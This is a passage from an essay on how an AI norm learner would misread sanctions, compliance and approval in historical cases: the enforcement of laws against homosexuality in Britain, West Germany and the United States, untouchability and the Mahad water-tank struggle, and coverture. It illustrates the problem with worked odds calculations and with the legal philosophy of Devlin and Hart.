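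The Report also found, in Lafitte's summary, that the law caught only a "tiny fraction" of punishable acts and that enforcement varied with local police attitudes and waves of public feeling. In the three years to March 1956, courts in England and Wales convicted 480 men for acts with consenting adults in private, or about 160 a year. Nobody knows how many such acts there were. But if just 50,000 men had each had sex with another man in private once a fortnight, the risk of conviction would have been about 1 in 8,000 per occasion.

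A study by Cambridge criminologists, which the Home Office cited to the committee, found even fewer private cases. It covered sexual offences reported in 14 police areas in 1947, including homosexual offences for which courts convicted 982 people. Only one case involved two adults in private, and the police learned of it because one of the men had attempted suicide. Of those convicted, 729 had committed lesser offences in public places, mainly parks and urinals. The other 253 cases involved 402 male victims or accomplices, the great majority of them under 16.

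A learner that pooled these cases would have made a serious mistake, because many of them concerned the sexual abuse of children, which is wrong whatever the sex of the adult or child. If its candidate norms left out age, it would have taken the punishment of child abuse as evidence of a rule against sex between men.

West German statistics have a similar flaw. Courts there convicted about 53,700 men between 1950 and 1969, but Zinn (2025), in *Homosexuelle vor Gericht*, notes that these totals do not separate simple homosexuality (Paragraph 175) from the seduction of minors and prostitution (Paragraph 175a). VICE's *Gay German Men Are Seeking Reparations for a Homophobic Nazi Law* reports at least 1,700 sentences in 1950 and a peak of almost 4,000 convictions in 1959.

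Zinn analysed 1,526 judgments by Frankfurt courts from 1946 to 1965 and read 60 from 1959 closely. Cases became more frequent in the late 1950s, but they centred on youths, prostitutes and public places. Sex between adult men in private seldom came to court, and when it did, the case often ended in dismissal, acquittal or a fine.

In the United States, too, public conduct carried most of the risk. The legal scholar William Eskridge estimated in *Gaylaw* (1999) that American authorities punished as many as a million gay men and lesbians between 1946 and 1961, for conduct that included dancing, kissing and holding hands. Prosecutions for private sex were rare. In *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 case that ended the remaining sodomy laws, the Supreme Court noted that states tended not to enforce them against consenting adults in private. Texas had admitted in 1994 that it had never prosecuted anyone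 for this, according to the extract published by the National Constitution Center. Police arrested John Lawrence only because a false report about a man with a gun led them to enter his Houston flat in 1998.

### Eight punishments in ten thousand

Suppose a learner could somehow observe 10,000 private acts between men, and eight of those acts led to punishment. These numbers are invented. As before, the learner starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a rule exists and uses Cranefield and colleagues' formula. The table shows how its conclusion changes with two of the formula's settings.

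| Share of violations it expects to see punished | Stray punishments it expects | Punishments predicted if the rule exists | Punishments predicted if there is no rule | Final odds of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 10,000 acts | about 4,000 | 1 | practically zero |
| 0.08% | 1 in 10,000 acts | 9 | 1 | 145 to 1 |
| 0.08% | 1 in 100 acts | 108 | 100 | 1 to 160,000 |

A learner that expects 40% enforcement concludes that no rule exists, because eight punishments are far closer to the one it would expect by chance than to the 4,000 it would expect if there were a rule. The evidence only rules out a strictly enforced rule, but the learner has no hypothesis for a rule that people hardly ever enforce. If it expects 0.08% enforcement instead, the same eight punishments almost match its prediction of nine, and it becomes nearly certain that there is a rule.

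The assumed rate of stray punishments can reverse the result again. Cranefield and colleagues set it at 1 in 100 in their simulations. At that rate, the learner expects about 100 punishments even without a rule, and more with one. It sees only eight, so the hypothesis that there is no rule fits better.

A designer could have the machine estimate the enforcement rate from its data instead of assuming one. *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* does this with a year of news records about dealings between governments. For the six norms with the highest odds, the estimated probability that a violation drew a sanction was between 0.4% and 3.2%. The odds were high largely because governments often did what the norms required. But this method needs data that include unpunished violations, and no archive recorded sex between men at home.

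Evidence of obedience would not have supplied the missing information. A Black passenger who walked past empty front seats probably did so because of the rule, but most men who don't have sex with men don't want to. A learner that assumed all men were equally attracted to both sexes would have counted every husband who had sex with his wife as evidence that the law was working.

### Learning from police files

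A machine trained on court records would have seen only the eight punished acts and none of the other 9,992. Without those unpunished acts to lower the odds, the learner that expects 40% enforcement would accept the rule instead of rejecting it, at odds of a 27-digit number to 1. The learner in the second row of the table would reach about 430,000 to 1. Both would be right that a rule existed, but neither could estimate a man's risk of punishment, because every act in the files had led to punishment.

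British officials misread the same kind of record. The Home Office told Wolfenden's committee that there could be "little doubt" that homosexual offences had become substantially more common since the war. Lewis attributes most of the rise to decisions by a few London police districts and some provincial forces, and notes that the Scottish figures had changed little. Lafitte reports that when a local government association asked chief constables about the trend, most of those who gave an opinion attributed it to better police supervision. Prosecutions and convictions of adult men then fell by 14% in 1956, which is hard to explain by a sudden change in how often men had sex with each other.

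In Frankfurt, one informant's statements led to so many cases that homosexuality could have seemed to be spreading. In July 1950 the police arrested Otto Blankenstein, aged 17, on suspicion of prostitution. He reportedly admitted to 200 sexual encounters with 70 men, and officers are said to have driven him round the city so that he could point them out. By the end of September, prosecutors had opened 150 cases against 200 suspects. Zinn traces the campaign to a decree from the state's justice minister on protecting young people and to the ambition of a newly appointed prosecutor. A learner that watched only the courts would have concluded that the law had just come into force, although it dated from 1871.

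The wave also provoked opposition, and newspapers compared the trials with Nazi persecution, partly because the judge had worked in the Frankfurt prosecutors' section for homosexual offences in 1938. Cases of simple homosexuality then fell markedly. A learner might have concluded that the norm was fading, though the statute had not changed and prosecutions would rise again within a few years. More arrests can also reflect where the police chose to look, and software that sends patrols wherever past arrests were most frequent has the same problem.

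### Rules about places and confessions

A learner looking for rules about places in 1950s London would have found several. Two constables told Wolfenden's committee how plain-clothes officers worked together to watch public lavatories for long periods. Men looked for partners in the dimly lit urinals of Mayfair and Soho at lunchtime, and in the brighter ones of Chelsea in the evening. From the arrests, the learner could have inferred a rule against lingering in a Soho lavatory at lunchtime, which would have been more useful than the statute for avoiding arrest.

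Wolfenden seems to have learned much the same rule. According to Lewis, he thought it wise to avoid public lavatories in the West End while the committee sat. Some witnesses had suggested that officers took short cuts because magistrates would believe them, so even a man with no interest in sex there had something to fear. His avoidance would have counted as one more act of obedience in the odds formula.

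Entrapment would have made the evidence even harder to interpret. American vice squads used decoys, officers who posed as willing partners and arrested men who responded. An onlooker would see two men linger and exchange glances, and then see one arrest the other. A learner that did not know which man was the policeman would record two violations, only one of them punished. After enough such arrests, it might infer a rule against making the first move, because decoys waited for the other man to make it.

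From punishments for private acts, the learner might have inferred a rule against getting caught. Of the 480 men convicted of private acts with adults, 449 had made written admissions, because the police could seldom get any other corroboration. The sex could have taken place months before the punishment, while the most recent events would have been a police interview and the signing of a statement. Savarimuthu's algorithm uses only the last few events before a sanction, so it might have inferred a norm against signing statements. Scottish practice suggests that refusing to sign would have helped men avoid punishment. Courts there were stricter about admitting confessions, written admissions were unusual, and there were markedly fewer prosecutions.

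The Wolfenden Report proposed writing the distinction between public and private into law. According to the historian Weeks, its reasoning was that the law should partly withdraw from private behaviour but continue to uphold public standards, more strongly if necessary. Parliament rejected a motion to carry out the Report's proposals in 1960 and did not legalise private acts in England and Wales until 1967. In the meantime, the courts continued to convict men. Earl Bathurst, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that they had convicted 816 men aged 21 or over of buggery or indecency in 1958 and 959 in 1959 (Hansard, 1961).

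### Blackmail and dismissal

Nearly half of the blackmail cases reported to the police in Britain concerned homosexual acts. Victims had good reason not to report blackmail, because the police sometimes prosecuted both the victim and his blackmailer for the acts they had committed together. A learner would have found blackmail even harder to detect than sex, since an onlooker could see only one man handing another money.

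Critics of the 1885 law argued that it encouraged blackmail. The Home Office replied that victims probably feared social exposure more than prosecution. It said the same kind of blackmail took place in countries where homosexual acts were legal, and that blackmailers in Britain also exploited adultery, which was not a crime. If that is right, blackmail is evidence that people disapproved of homosexuality whether or not it was illegal. But the people whose disapproval the victim feared were his family, neighbours and employer. The blackmailer need not have minded homosexuality, and he could keep collecting money only while the secret held. A machine that assumes people disapprove of whatever they make others suffer for would have wrongly concluded that the blackmailer disapproved too.

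Employers could punish a man without proving anything in court. In the United States, an executive order of 1953 listed "sexual perversion" among the reasons for judging a federal employee a security risk, and thousands of people lost their jobs. In 1956 Goronwy Rees, the head of a Welsh university college, had to resign from Wolfenden's committee after a newspaper series revealed his close friendship with Guy Burgess, a homosexual diplomat who had spied for the Soviet Union. Wolfenden and a senior Home Office official believed that Rees's signature would discredit any report in favour of reform. Rees had broken no law against homosexuality and said he was heterosexual. Because Burgess was both homosexual and a traitor, a learner could not easily have worked out which of these facts had led to Rees's removal.

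### Devlin's argument from disgust

The Wolfenden Report held that some private morality and immorality is "not the law's business" (quoted in UK Parliament, *Wolfenden Report*). In 1959 Patrick Devlin, an English judge, attacked this principle in a lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*. H. L. A. Hart answered him in an article that year and at greater length in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). They disagreed about what a legislature may conclude from the fact that most people strongly condemn an act, and a norm learner faces almost the same question.

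Devlin argued that shared moral ideas hold a society together. If those ideas decay, the society may fall apart, so it has the same right to defend them by law as to defend itself against treason. In principle, therefore, no area of private life is beyond the law's reach. Devlin proposed identifying the shared morality by asking what an ordinary, right-minded person, such as a juror, believes, even if that person can't give reasons.

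Devlin did not think a majority's dislike was enough to justify a criminal law. He thought society should tolerate as much individual freedom as its integrity allows, and that the law should punish only what lies beyond the limits of tolerance. He looked for those limits in the ordinary person's "intolerance, indignation and disgust". If people considered homosexuality calmly and still found it so abominable that its mere presence was an offence, he did not see how society could be denied the right to eradicate it. He also accepted that the limits of tolerance change over time.

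The important premise for a norm learner is that strong and widespread feeling is enough to justify enforcement, whether or not it rests on good reasons. A machine built on that premise would only need to measure the feeling. But Devlin would have had reason to reject arrests as the measure. The arrests in this history came from patrol routes, an ambitious prosecutor and frightened men's confessions, so they give little evidence of what a juror would feel after calm reflection. Long prison sentences don't provide that evidence either, because they show how judges and legislators felt, perhaps decades earlier.

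Devlin's premise has some merit. A legislature that overrules the moral convictions of most citizens has to rely on somebody's judgment, and citizens may reasonably ask why that person's judgment should count for more than theirs. They would have even more reason to ask this about a machine that decided for itself which of a society's rules deserved respect.

### Hart's reply

Hart objected that Devlin had produced no evidence that private departures from accepted sexual morality endanger a society, as treason does. Devlin could avoid the need for evidence by defining a society as identical with its current moral code, but then any change in the code, such as people becoming more tolerant, would absurdly count as the end of that society.

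He also distinguished two meanings of "morality". Positive morality is the set of moral rules that a society accepts. Critical morality consists of the general principles that people use to judge institutions, including positive morality. Whether the criminal law should enforce positive morality is a question for critical morality, so the fact that a society accepts a rule cannot settle it.

This distinction applies to a norm learner. Everything it can observe, including arrests, scolding and compliance, is at most evidence of positive morality. Even if it knew every citizen's feelings perfectly, it would have evidence only of what people accept.

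Hart also argued in his article that before turning disgust into law, a legislator should ask whether it rests on ignorance, superstition or misunderstanding. A machine could do part of this. Feelings about homosexuality had a long history of false beliefs behind them. Lafitte, drawing on the work of the theologian Derrick Sherwin Bailey, describes how medieval Christians blamed "sodomites", among other scapegoats, for floods, earthquakes and famines. In the 1950s, a judge told a court in Somerset that the vice spread "like a pestilence", and several of Wolfenden's witnesses claimed that homosexuals were a danger to boys in general. A learner with suitable evidence could have tested these factual claims and, if they proved false, given less weight to the disgust that depended on them.

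That test has limits, because some people would have kept condemning homosexuality on religious grounds even after giving up every false belief about earthquakes and contagion. Hart's distinction also gives a machine no way to find the right critical principles. Ronald Dworkin's later proposal to sift out prejudice and Jeremy Bentham's much older manuscripts both address this problem.

### Most people did disapprove

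The learner's conclusion about whether a rule was in force would have depended on its settings and on whether its data included anything besides police files. Its most accurate predictions would have been about lavatories, informants and signed statements. The odds would still have understated the danger because they ignore severity. In May 1954 a judge sentenced Gilbert Nixon, a company director and decorated army officer, to 12 months in prison for gross indecency. Just afterwards, Nixon killed himself with cyanide in his cell.

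The learner would have judged public approval more accurately here than in the segregated South. Lewis describes the British public of the mid-1950s as largely hostile to legalising homosexual acts. But people could condemn the acts without wanting the law to punish them. A Roman Catholic advisory committee considered them sins but told Wolfenden's committee that criminal penalties for private acts between responsible adults were not justified. Church of England spokesmen took a similar position. A learner that treated the absence of punishment as approval would have made a different mistake about women. It would have found no prosecutions for consensual sex between them and concluded that people did not mind, even though a court had suppressed Radclyffe Hall's lesbian novel *The Well of Loneliness* in 1928.

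Because disapproval was widespread, this case shows more clearly than segregation that the learner could have been right about what most people thought and still have had no grounds for concluding that the act was wrong. Wolfenden's committee considered and rejected each argument that private sex between men harmed the public more than adultery, fornication or sex between women, none of which was a crime. A norm learner whose formula has no term for harm could not have followed that reasoning.

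## What would it have concluded from caste restrictions?

India has thousands of castes. People inherit their caste from their parents, traditionally marry within it, and often inherit an occupation with it. Hindu texts sort castes into four ranked classes, from Brahmins (priests) at the top to Shudras (labourers and servants) at the bottom. Below all four were the people whom others called untouchables, because members of higher castes believed their touch polluted food, water and people. British officials called them the Depressed Classes. Many now call themselves Dalits, and the term in Indian law is Scheduled Castes.

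Custom kept untouchables away from wells and temples that higher castes used. B. R. Ambedkar, a lawyer from an untouchable caste who later led the drafting of India's constitution, describes such refusals from his own life in *Waiting for a Visa*. Custom also assigned untouchables work such as sweeping and removing dead cattle, and shut them out of many other trades. In many places they could not wear fine clothes or jewellery. Custom forbade nearly everyone to marry outside their caste.

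In Montgomery, bus drivers who enforced segregation had police powers, but caste rules relied much more on private people. A council of caste elders could outcaste a member who married or ate with someone the rules forbade, after which nobody in the caste would share a meal with the offender or marry into the family. Rulers sometimes enforced caste rules too. In the eighteenth century the Peshwas, Brahmin ministers who ruled the Maratha kingdom of western India, reportedly barred untouchables from the city of Poona at certain hours and made them wear pots round their necks to spit into at other times. That description comes from a biographer of Ambedkar who wrote long afterwards, so it is weak evidence of how often anyone enforced these rules.

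### A punishment made of lawful acts

The usual sanction against untouchables was the boycott. *Depressed Classes and Social Boycott*, from the online archive Constitution of India, reproduces the findings of a committee that the Bombay government appointed in 1928. Most untouchables depended on higher-caste villagers for land or work. When they used the common well, landowners evicted them, employers dismissed them and the village shopkeeper refused to sell them food. Sometimes the boycotters also closed the paths to them. Villagers also declared boycotts because an untouchable had bought land, worn good clothes or ridden a horse through the street to his wedding.

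A norm learner would have missed most of this, as it would have missed the dismissals and evictions in the American South. A boycott also punishes a whole family, including people who never went near the well. To detect a boycott, the learner would need to connect twenty lawful refusals that began in the same week against the same people.

The committee found that open violence was rare and attributed this to the danger of prosecution. It considered the boycott more effective than violence, and more dangerous because it "passes as a lawful method". Better policing may therefore have replaced punishments that an AI could detect with ones it would miss. An AI that counted only beatings would have concluded that the rule was weakening.

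### The tank at Mahad

Mahad, a market town south of Bombay, had seven or eight thousand inhabitants, fewer than 400 of them untouchables. Its main source of water was the Chawdar Tank, a reservoir of four to five acres. Untouchables from the surrounding villages had to visit the town to shop and deliver taxes for village officials. Ambedkar recalled that the only water open to them was a choked well some distance from the centre.

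In 1923 the Bombay legislature resolved that untouchables should be allowed to use every publicly funded well, school and office. The provincial government only asked district officers to advise local councils to consider it. Mahad's council replied in January 1924 that it had no objection, but it put up no sign, and for three years no untouchable drank from the town's water tank.

A learner watching the tank in those years would have seen no violations and no sanctions, but it could still have found the rule quickly. Walking past the tank was very inconvenient, so suppose that only one thirsty visitor in twenty would do it if nothing forbade drinking there. Suppose also, as in earlier examples, that 70% of people comply with any rule that exists. Each untouchable who walks past then multiplies the odds of a rule by about 14, and three of them would turn odds of 1 to 100 into about 29 to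 1.

Ambedkar and his colleagues decided to use the right the council had granted. *Mahad Satyagraha Not for Water but to Establish Human Rights* (2023), from *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar: Writings and Speeches*, collects press reports, police files and court judgments about what followed. On 20 March 1927, Ambedkar led the delegates of a conference of untouchables to the tank and drank from it, and they did the same. Ambedkar and the *Bombay Chronicle* put attendance at over 2,500, while his biographer gives 10,000.

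Nobody stopped them, but about two hours later some townspeople spread a false rumour that the untouchables also planned to enter a temple. Men with bamboo sticks then attacked delegates who were eating, packing or walking home, and wounded about twenty. They also sent messages telling villagers to punish returning delegates, and assaults followed in the villages too.

Savarimuthu's algorithm examines only the last few events before a sanction, so it would have found people eating, handling luggage and walking through town. It could have asked an attacker what the offence was, but he might well have said it concerned the temple, though nobody had entered it. A speaker at a later meeting said that the crowd beat a cobbler named Rajbhoj for drawing water, although another man had drawn it.

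The march poses a different problem for the odds formula, because the result depends on how the learner counts violations. If 2,500 people drank and twenty suffered for it, the learner has seen 2,480 unpunished violations. At the settings used for the buses, these would reduce the odds of a rule to a decimal point followed by more than 500 zeros, even though the town enforced the rule most violently that day. If the learner instead treats the march as one act by one group and the riot as one response, the odds rise about fortyfold. The second count is better because the riot punished the group, but a designer would have to think of it beforehand.

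### What the purification showed

Brahmin priests then purified the tank. They took out water in 108 earthen pots and dipped pots of curd, milk, cow dung and cow urine into the tank while reciting sacred verses. Higher-caste residents later told a court that the ceremonies had been expensive and that they had gone without the tank's water for about a day.

A learner trying to infer people's reasons would have found better evidence in the ritual than in the beatings. A man may join a riot because he enjoys it, but going without water for a day suggests that at least some residents really believed in pollution. Ambedkar disagreed, telling his followers that their opponents were afraid of losing their superiority and did not really think the water would spoil. He had a good argument, since Muslims and Christians drank from the tank undisturbed, and so did cattle that untouchables owned.

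Both explanations could be true, of different people or even of the same person. Someone who believes in pollution can also enjoy the rank that the belief gives them. Some residents may have stayed away from the water only because their neighbours were watching.

### Whose sanctions should it count?

On 6 June 1927 the district magistrate sentenced five of the attackers to four months in prison. A learner would then have seen townspeople punish people for drinking, and the government punish the attackers for doing so. Ambedkar doubted that the attackers would have faced justice if the district's chief officers had been Hindus. The government's position then changed repeatedly.

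| Date | Official decision | Could untouchables lawfully draw water? |
|---|---|---|
| January 1924 | Town council opens the tank | Yes |
| August 1927 | Council withdraws its permission | Disputed |
| December 1927 | Local judge issues a temporary ban | No |
| February 1928 | The same judge lifts it | Yes |
| March 1928 | District court restores it | No |
| June 1931 | Trial court rejects the higher castes' claim | Yes, subject to appeal |
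| March 1937 | Bombay High Court rejects the final appeal | Yes |

The Supreme Court of India's *Mahad Satyagraha* attributes the council's change of mind to pressure from what it calls the oppressor castes. That autumn the district magistrate still considered the tank public and refused to ban untouchables from it. Nine higher-caste residents then went to court, claiming the tank was their private property.

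A learner that counted only official sanctions would have tracked these decisions fairly well, but following its advice would have been dangerous. In 1926 it would have told an untouchable that he could drink from the tank, where he risked a beating. A learner that counted only the neighbours' sanctions would have kept him from the beating, but he would never have used a right he had. Pooling the two kinds of evidence would be worse than using either alone. The prison sentences and the riot would partly cancel out, leaving the learner unsure whether any rule existed, when in fact there were two clear rules that contradicted each other.

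The best solution is to keep a separate estimate for each group that enforces rules. The learner could then report that the government allowed untouchables to drink and that higher-caste residents attacked them for it. Separate estimates still would not determine which rule the learner itself should follow.

Even with separate estimates, the learner could misread why people obeyed. At a second conference that December, 3,884 people registered within an hour as willing to go to prison for breaking the judge's ban. Ambedkar persuaded them to wait for the verdict because he did not want to turn the government against them. The next day the delegates marched round the tank without drinking. They were obeying the court, but a learner that assumed they were following the caste rule would have counted every marcher as evidence for that rule.

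### How the judges reasoned

The judges at Mahad had much the same evidence as a norm learner would, and they made some mistakes in interpreting it. G. V. Vaidya, the local judge, granted the temporary ban because he thought higher-caste residents would suffer severely if they couldn't use the water. He wrote that Untouchables would suffer no inconvenience, since they would continue as before. He did not count the hardship they already faced, although water for the March conference alone had cost 15 rupees a day.

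This matters to anyone who would fix a norm learner by giving it a measure of harm. If it measures harm as a change from the present, abolishing an unjust rule counts as harm to the people who benefit from it, while keeping the rule doesn't count as harm to its victims. Vaidya included both sides in his calculation and still reached a very unfair result.

Ten weeks later he reversed himself, because land records and an inscription at the tank had convinced him that it was public property. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar* records that he apologised for "heaping one more wrong" on people who already suffered cruel injustices. He also held that untouchables had not lost their right to the water, however long they had left it unused. A learner that treats every act of avoidance as evidence for a rule cannot represent a right that people are too frightened to use.

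By the time the case reached the High Court, the higher castes had given up their claim to own the tank and relied on immemorial custom. Witnesses established that untouchables had not used the tank within living memory. Justice Broomfield noted that there was no record of anyone actively keeping them out before 1927, because no attempt to drink there had been recorded. He attributed this to "mutual acceptance" of untouchability, which until recently nobody had openly challenged.

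That was too generous to the custom, since according to Ambedkar, untouchables in the region had a long history of petitions and protests before they turned to direct action around 1920. But Broomfield refused to assume that a practice had always existed just because old residents remembered it. The houses around the tank might be fairly recent, and the region had had a turbulent history. The higher castes lost because they could not show that their custom was old enough.

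### Akerlof's model: a rule that few people want

People at Mahad may not have approved of the rule, even though they joined the riot and the boycotts in large numbers. In *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976), the economist George Akerlof described an economy in which people obey and enforce caste rules because they expect to suffer if they don't.

His model has two castes, whose members are equally able, and three kinds of work: skilled, unskilled and scavenging. The caste code reserves skilled jobs, the most productive, for the dominant caste. An employer should therefore be able to make a profit by hiring lower-caste workers for skilled jobs at less than the usual wage and selling the goods more cheaply. If enough employers did so, competition would destroy the code.

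The code survives because it also applies to customers. Anyone who buys from an employer who has broken it becomes an outcaste and can work only as a scavenger, so a customer would be giving up their livelihood for a small discount. Employers expect that they would have no customers if they hired a lower-caste worker for a skilled job, so none of them does. The code can persist in this economy even if nobody believes in caste, as long as each person expects the others to enforce it.

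In an invented example, a shopkeeper earns one rupee a month from each of 100 higher-caste households, and could earn another five by selling to five families under boycott. If he sells to them and the other 100 households stop buying from him, his income falls from 100 rupees to five. Defying the boycott pays only if more than 95 of the 100 stay. Even if none of them cares whom he serves, they may leave, because any household that keeps buying from him risks being boycotted too. If everyone expected everyone else to ignore the boycott, he would sell to all 105 families, and that arrangement would be just as stable.

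No one person can move the village from one arrangement to the other. A group might, if it were large enough for its members to trade only with each other. In March 1928 about 150 people of different castes, a third of them untouchables, ate together in a Bombay hall. They broke the rule as a group, and in a large city they could find other people to work for and buy from, whereas a shopkeeper in Mahad had much less choice.

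### What the learner sees in that village

In the settled state of Akerlof's model, nobody breaks the code, so nobody is punished. A learner would see employers turn away capable workers, but it would not see customers refuse bargains, because nobody offers any. A learner using Oldenburg and Tan's method, which infers rules from what people give up, would easily discover the code. A learner that equated the absence of punishment with approval, as the agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' games do, would conclude that everybody was content.

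Suppose one employer does break the code, perhaps by mistake, and the whole village shuns him. Unlike scolding a litterer, shunning him is poor evidence of conviction, because each of his customers gives up only a small discount to avoid ruin. A village of fanatics could produce the same boycott as a village where every household wishes the rule would disappear, and a learner could not tell them apart by counting participants. The economist Timur Kuran later called such public insincerity preference falsification.

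The learner could look at what happens to people who decline to punish. If villagers boycott them too, taking part is weak evidence of belief. If nothing happens to them and most people still join in, conviction becomes a better explanation. None of the odds formulas described so far includes sanctions against people who decline to punish.

Some events at Mahad fit the model. Local merchants refused to deal with the organisers of the December conference, who had to bring in ten days' supply of grain. No Hindu landowner would rent them a site, but a Muslim, over whom caste councils had no power, did. In March, several higher-caste speakers had publicly promised to help the untouchables, but Ambedkar writes that these speakers ran away as soon as someone proposed marching to the tank. They may never have meant it, or they may have been afraid of what their own caste would do to them.

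The model shows that a caste rule could survive without sincere support, but not that this one did. The model's villages have no violence once they settle, whereas Mahad had a riot. The dominant caste in any real village also gained from cheap labour and high rank, so many of its members had their own reasons to keep the rule. And the residents who paid for ten years of lawsuits did far more than they would have needed to do if they were only conforming out of fear.

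### Who does the punishing

The record of punishments would also have depended on who was willing and able to punish. *Caste and Punishment* (Hoff, Kshetramade and Fehr, 2011) tested willingness with an experiment in north Indian villages. One player could entrust money to a second, who could either share the proceeds or keep everything. A third player, who had lost nothing, could then spend some of their own money to fine the second. People are born into their caste, so differences between castes cannot come from certain kinds of people choosing to join one or the other.

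Low-caste players were much less willing to pay to punish someone who had cheated a member of their own caste. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, education and political experience. In an earlier version of the paper, Hoff and colleagues interpret the gap as a cultural difference in concern for one's own community. They suggest this difference may make collective action harder for low castes and so help keep them poor.

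The experiment concerned cheating, not access to wells or temples, so it doesn't show how eagerly anyone enforced untouchability. But if people punish those who cheat high-caste victims and not those who cheat low-caste ones, a norm learner would infer a strong rule against cheating high-caste people and conclude that wronging a low-caste person hardly counts as a violation. It would have learned this partly from the behaviour of low-caste people themselves.

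As an invented example, suppose high-caste villagers punish half of the offences against them and low-caste villagers punish a fifth. If everyone suffered the same number of offences, the high castes would impose 71% of all punishments in a village split equally between the two groups, and 98% in a town like Mahad, where untouchables made up about 5% of the population. A machine that learned from those punishments would in effect learn the standards of the higher castes.

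Outside a laboratory the imbalance was probably greater, since a labourer who punished his landlord could lose his home. Sometimes people also chose not to retaliate. After the attack at Mahad, about a hundred men waited at Ambedkar's lodgings for permission to fight back. Many of the delegates had fought in the First World War, and they outnumbered their attackers. Ambedkar asked them to keep the peace, and they did. The learner would have recorded that untouchables did not punish the people who had beaten them.

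### After abolition

The government's permission had changed little in the villages. In 1932, nine years after the legislature's resolution, an official inquiry found about 1,100 public wells in Nasik district where untouchables still could not draw water. Article 17 of independent India's constitution, in force since 1950, abolished untouchability and forbade its practice in any form.

The Untouchability (Offences) Act of 1955 added penalties for keeping people out of shops, temples and water sources on the ground of untouchability. It also made it an offence to help expel someone from a community for refusing to practise it. In Akerlof's terms, the legislators were trying to protect both the worker whom the code excludes and the customer who buys from the wrong shop.

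The practice outlived both laws. In the India Human Development Survey of 2011–12, interviewers asked more than 42,000 households whether any member practised untouchability. If the answer was no, they asked whether a person from a Scheduled Caste could enter the kitchen or use the household's utensils. In response to one question or the other, 27% of all households and 52% of Brahmin households acknowledged the practice. These figures are probably too low, because people had to admit to something disreputable to be counted. In a 2019–20 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of Indian adults said it was very important to stop women in their community from marrying into another caste, but 72% of adults outside the Scheduled Castes said they would accept a neighbour from one.

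Much of what the first survey found concerned cups and kitchens, so a learner that watched wells and temples would have missed it. The learner would also have seen few punishments, because guests who know they won't be welcome in a kitchen don't usually try to enter it. Savarimuthu's algorithm would have deleted the norm for lack of punishments, although a quarter of households still admitted to keeping it.

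### The question the High Court avoided

At Mahad, the learner could have been right throughout about whether a rule was in force, provided that it recorded the higher castes' rule separately from the law. It would have had little basis for concluding whether the higher castes approved of the rule, because belief, self-interest and fear of one's neighbours all produced the same behaviour. If it had concluded that untouchables approved because they had left the tank alone for generations, it would have made Broomfield's mistake, and the 3,884 people who volunteered for prison would have proved it wrong.

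The lawsuit nearly raised the question of whether drinking from the tank was wrong, because the court could uphold a custom only if it was immemorial, certain and not opposed to morality or public policy. One of Ambedkar's main reasons for obeying the ban and waiting for a verdict was that he wanted a court to declare untouchability invalid as contrary to morality or public policy. The High Court opened the tank but decided the case on the age of the custom, which disappointed him. A norm learner would have been less useful to him than the court, because it calculates only whether a custom exists and has no way to test whether the custom is moral.

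## What would it have concluded from coverture, which merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's?

The caste rules at Mahad left a record of beatings, boycotts and lawsuits. A norm learner would have had much less evidence of coverture, because courts applied it mainly by giving no legal effect to what wives did.

The English jurist William Blackstone gave the standard account of coverture in a passage reproduced in *William Blackstone on Marriage and Coverture, 1765*. He wrote that husband and wife were one person in law, and that "the very being or legal existence of the woman" was suspended during the marriage, or at least became part of her husband's. According to the National Constitution Center, American legal writers copied whole sections of Blackstone, and his version passed from their books into state laws and local practice.

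A husband owned his wife's wages and her personal property, such as money, furniture and shares. He controlled her land and took the income from it, but needed her consent to sell it. She could not make a contract or, with few exceptions, a will. According to Genfiles' *Womens Rights*, she could go to court only jointly with her husband or in his name. If the couple separated, he automatically kept the children.

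Legislators removed these disabilities piece by piece. The table gives some of the main dates.

| Rule under coverture | Reform in England | Reform in some American states |
|---|---|---|
| A wife's personal property became her husband's | 1870 in part, 1882 generally | New York 1848, Massachusetts 1855, Virginia 1877 |
| Her wages were his | 1857 for deserted wives, 1870 for all | New York 1860 |
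| She could not make contracts or sue alone | 1857 for separated wives, 1882 for wives with their own property | New York 1860 |
| She could not make a will | 1882 | Connecticut 1809 |
| A separated mother had no claim to her children | 1839 for children under seven, 1873 for those under 16 | New York 1860 (until 1862) |

Other legal restrictions on wives remained after these acts. Missouri gave wives control of their personal property in 1875 and of their land in 1889. In 1900, according to *Women and Wills* (2018), a married woman there still could not serve as executor of an estate, and a single woman who held the post lost it once the court learned she had married.

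### Void, but not forbidden

Suppose a wife signed a lease in the 1840s. Nobody would arrest, fine or shun her. If the landlord sued her for the rent, the court would find that no contract existed. Lawyers call an act without legal effect a nullity.

In "The Variety of Laws", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained why nullity, or lack of legal effect, is not a punishment. Criminal laws forbid conduct and attach a penalty to discourage it. Other laws give people powers, such as the power to marry or make a will, and set conditions for using them. An English will needs two witnesses. If a man finds only one, his will has no legal effect, but he has committed no offence. Some conditions concern the person, who must, for example, be adult and sane. Coverture in effect also required women to be unmarried.

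Some legal theorists had argued that nullity is a sanction, though sometimes a mild one. Hart replied that nullity may be welcome, since someone sued over a contract may be glad to learn that he was too young to make one. He added that rules about the form of a promise aren't meant to stop people from making promises in the wrong form, as the ban on theft is meant to stop theft. His most important argument was that a ban on theft would still make sense without a penalty, whereas a rule that a will needs two witnesses would mean nothing if courts also accepted wills with one. He compared the witness rule to the scoring rules of a game, which could not exist if a ball that missed the goal counted anyway.

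Hart had in mind rules that help people arrange their affairs, but coverture prevented wives from doing so. Nullity could also harm a wife far more than a fine would. The English writer Caroline Norton had separated from her husband George, who had agreed to pay her an allowance. When he stopped paying, he pointed out that she was still his wife and so could not have made a contract with him. But even a very harmful nullity gives a norm learner no punishment to observe. In this case, an observer would have seen only a man breaking a promise and suffering nothing for it.

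Norton tried to use the doctrine against her husband, George. Worsley recounts in *The Woman Who Lost Her Children* that she ran up debts in his name, and the tradesmen sued him for them. One case, in 1853, was over a carriage-maker's bill for £47, and George won because the bill dated from before he had stopped the allowance. An AI learning from the case would have seen a man face a lawsuit because his wife had used a carriage, and might well have looked for a rule about carriages rather than marriage.

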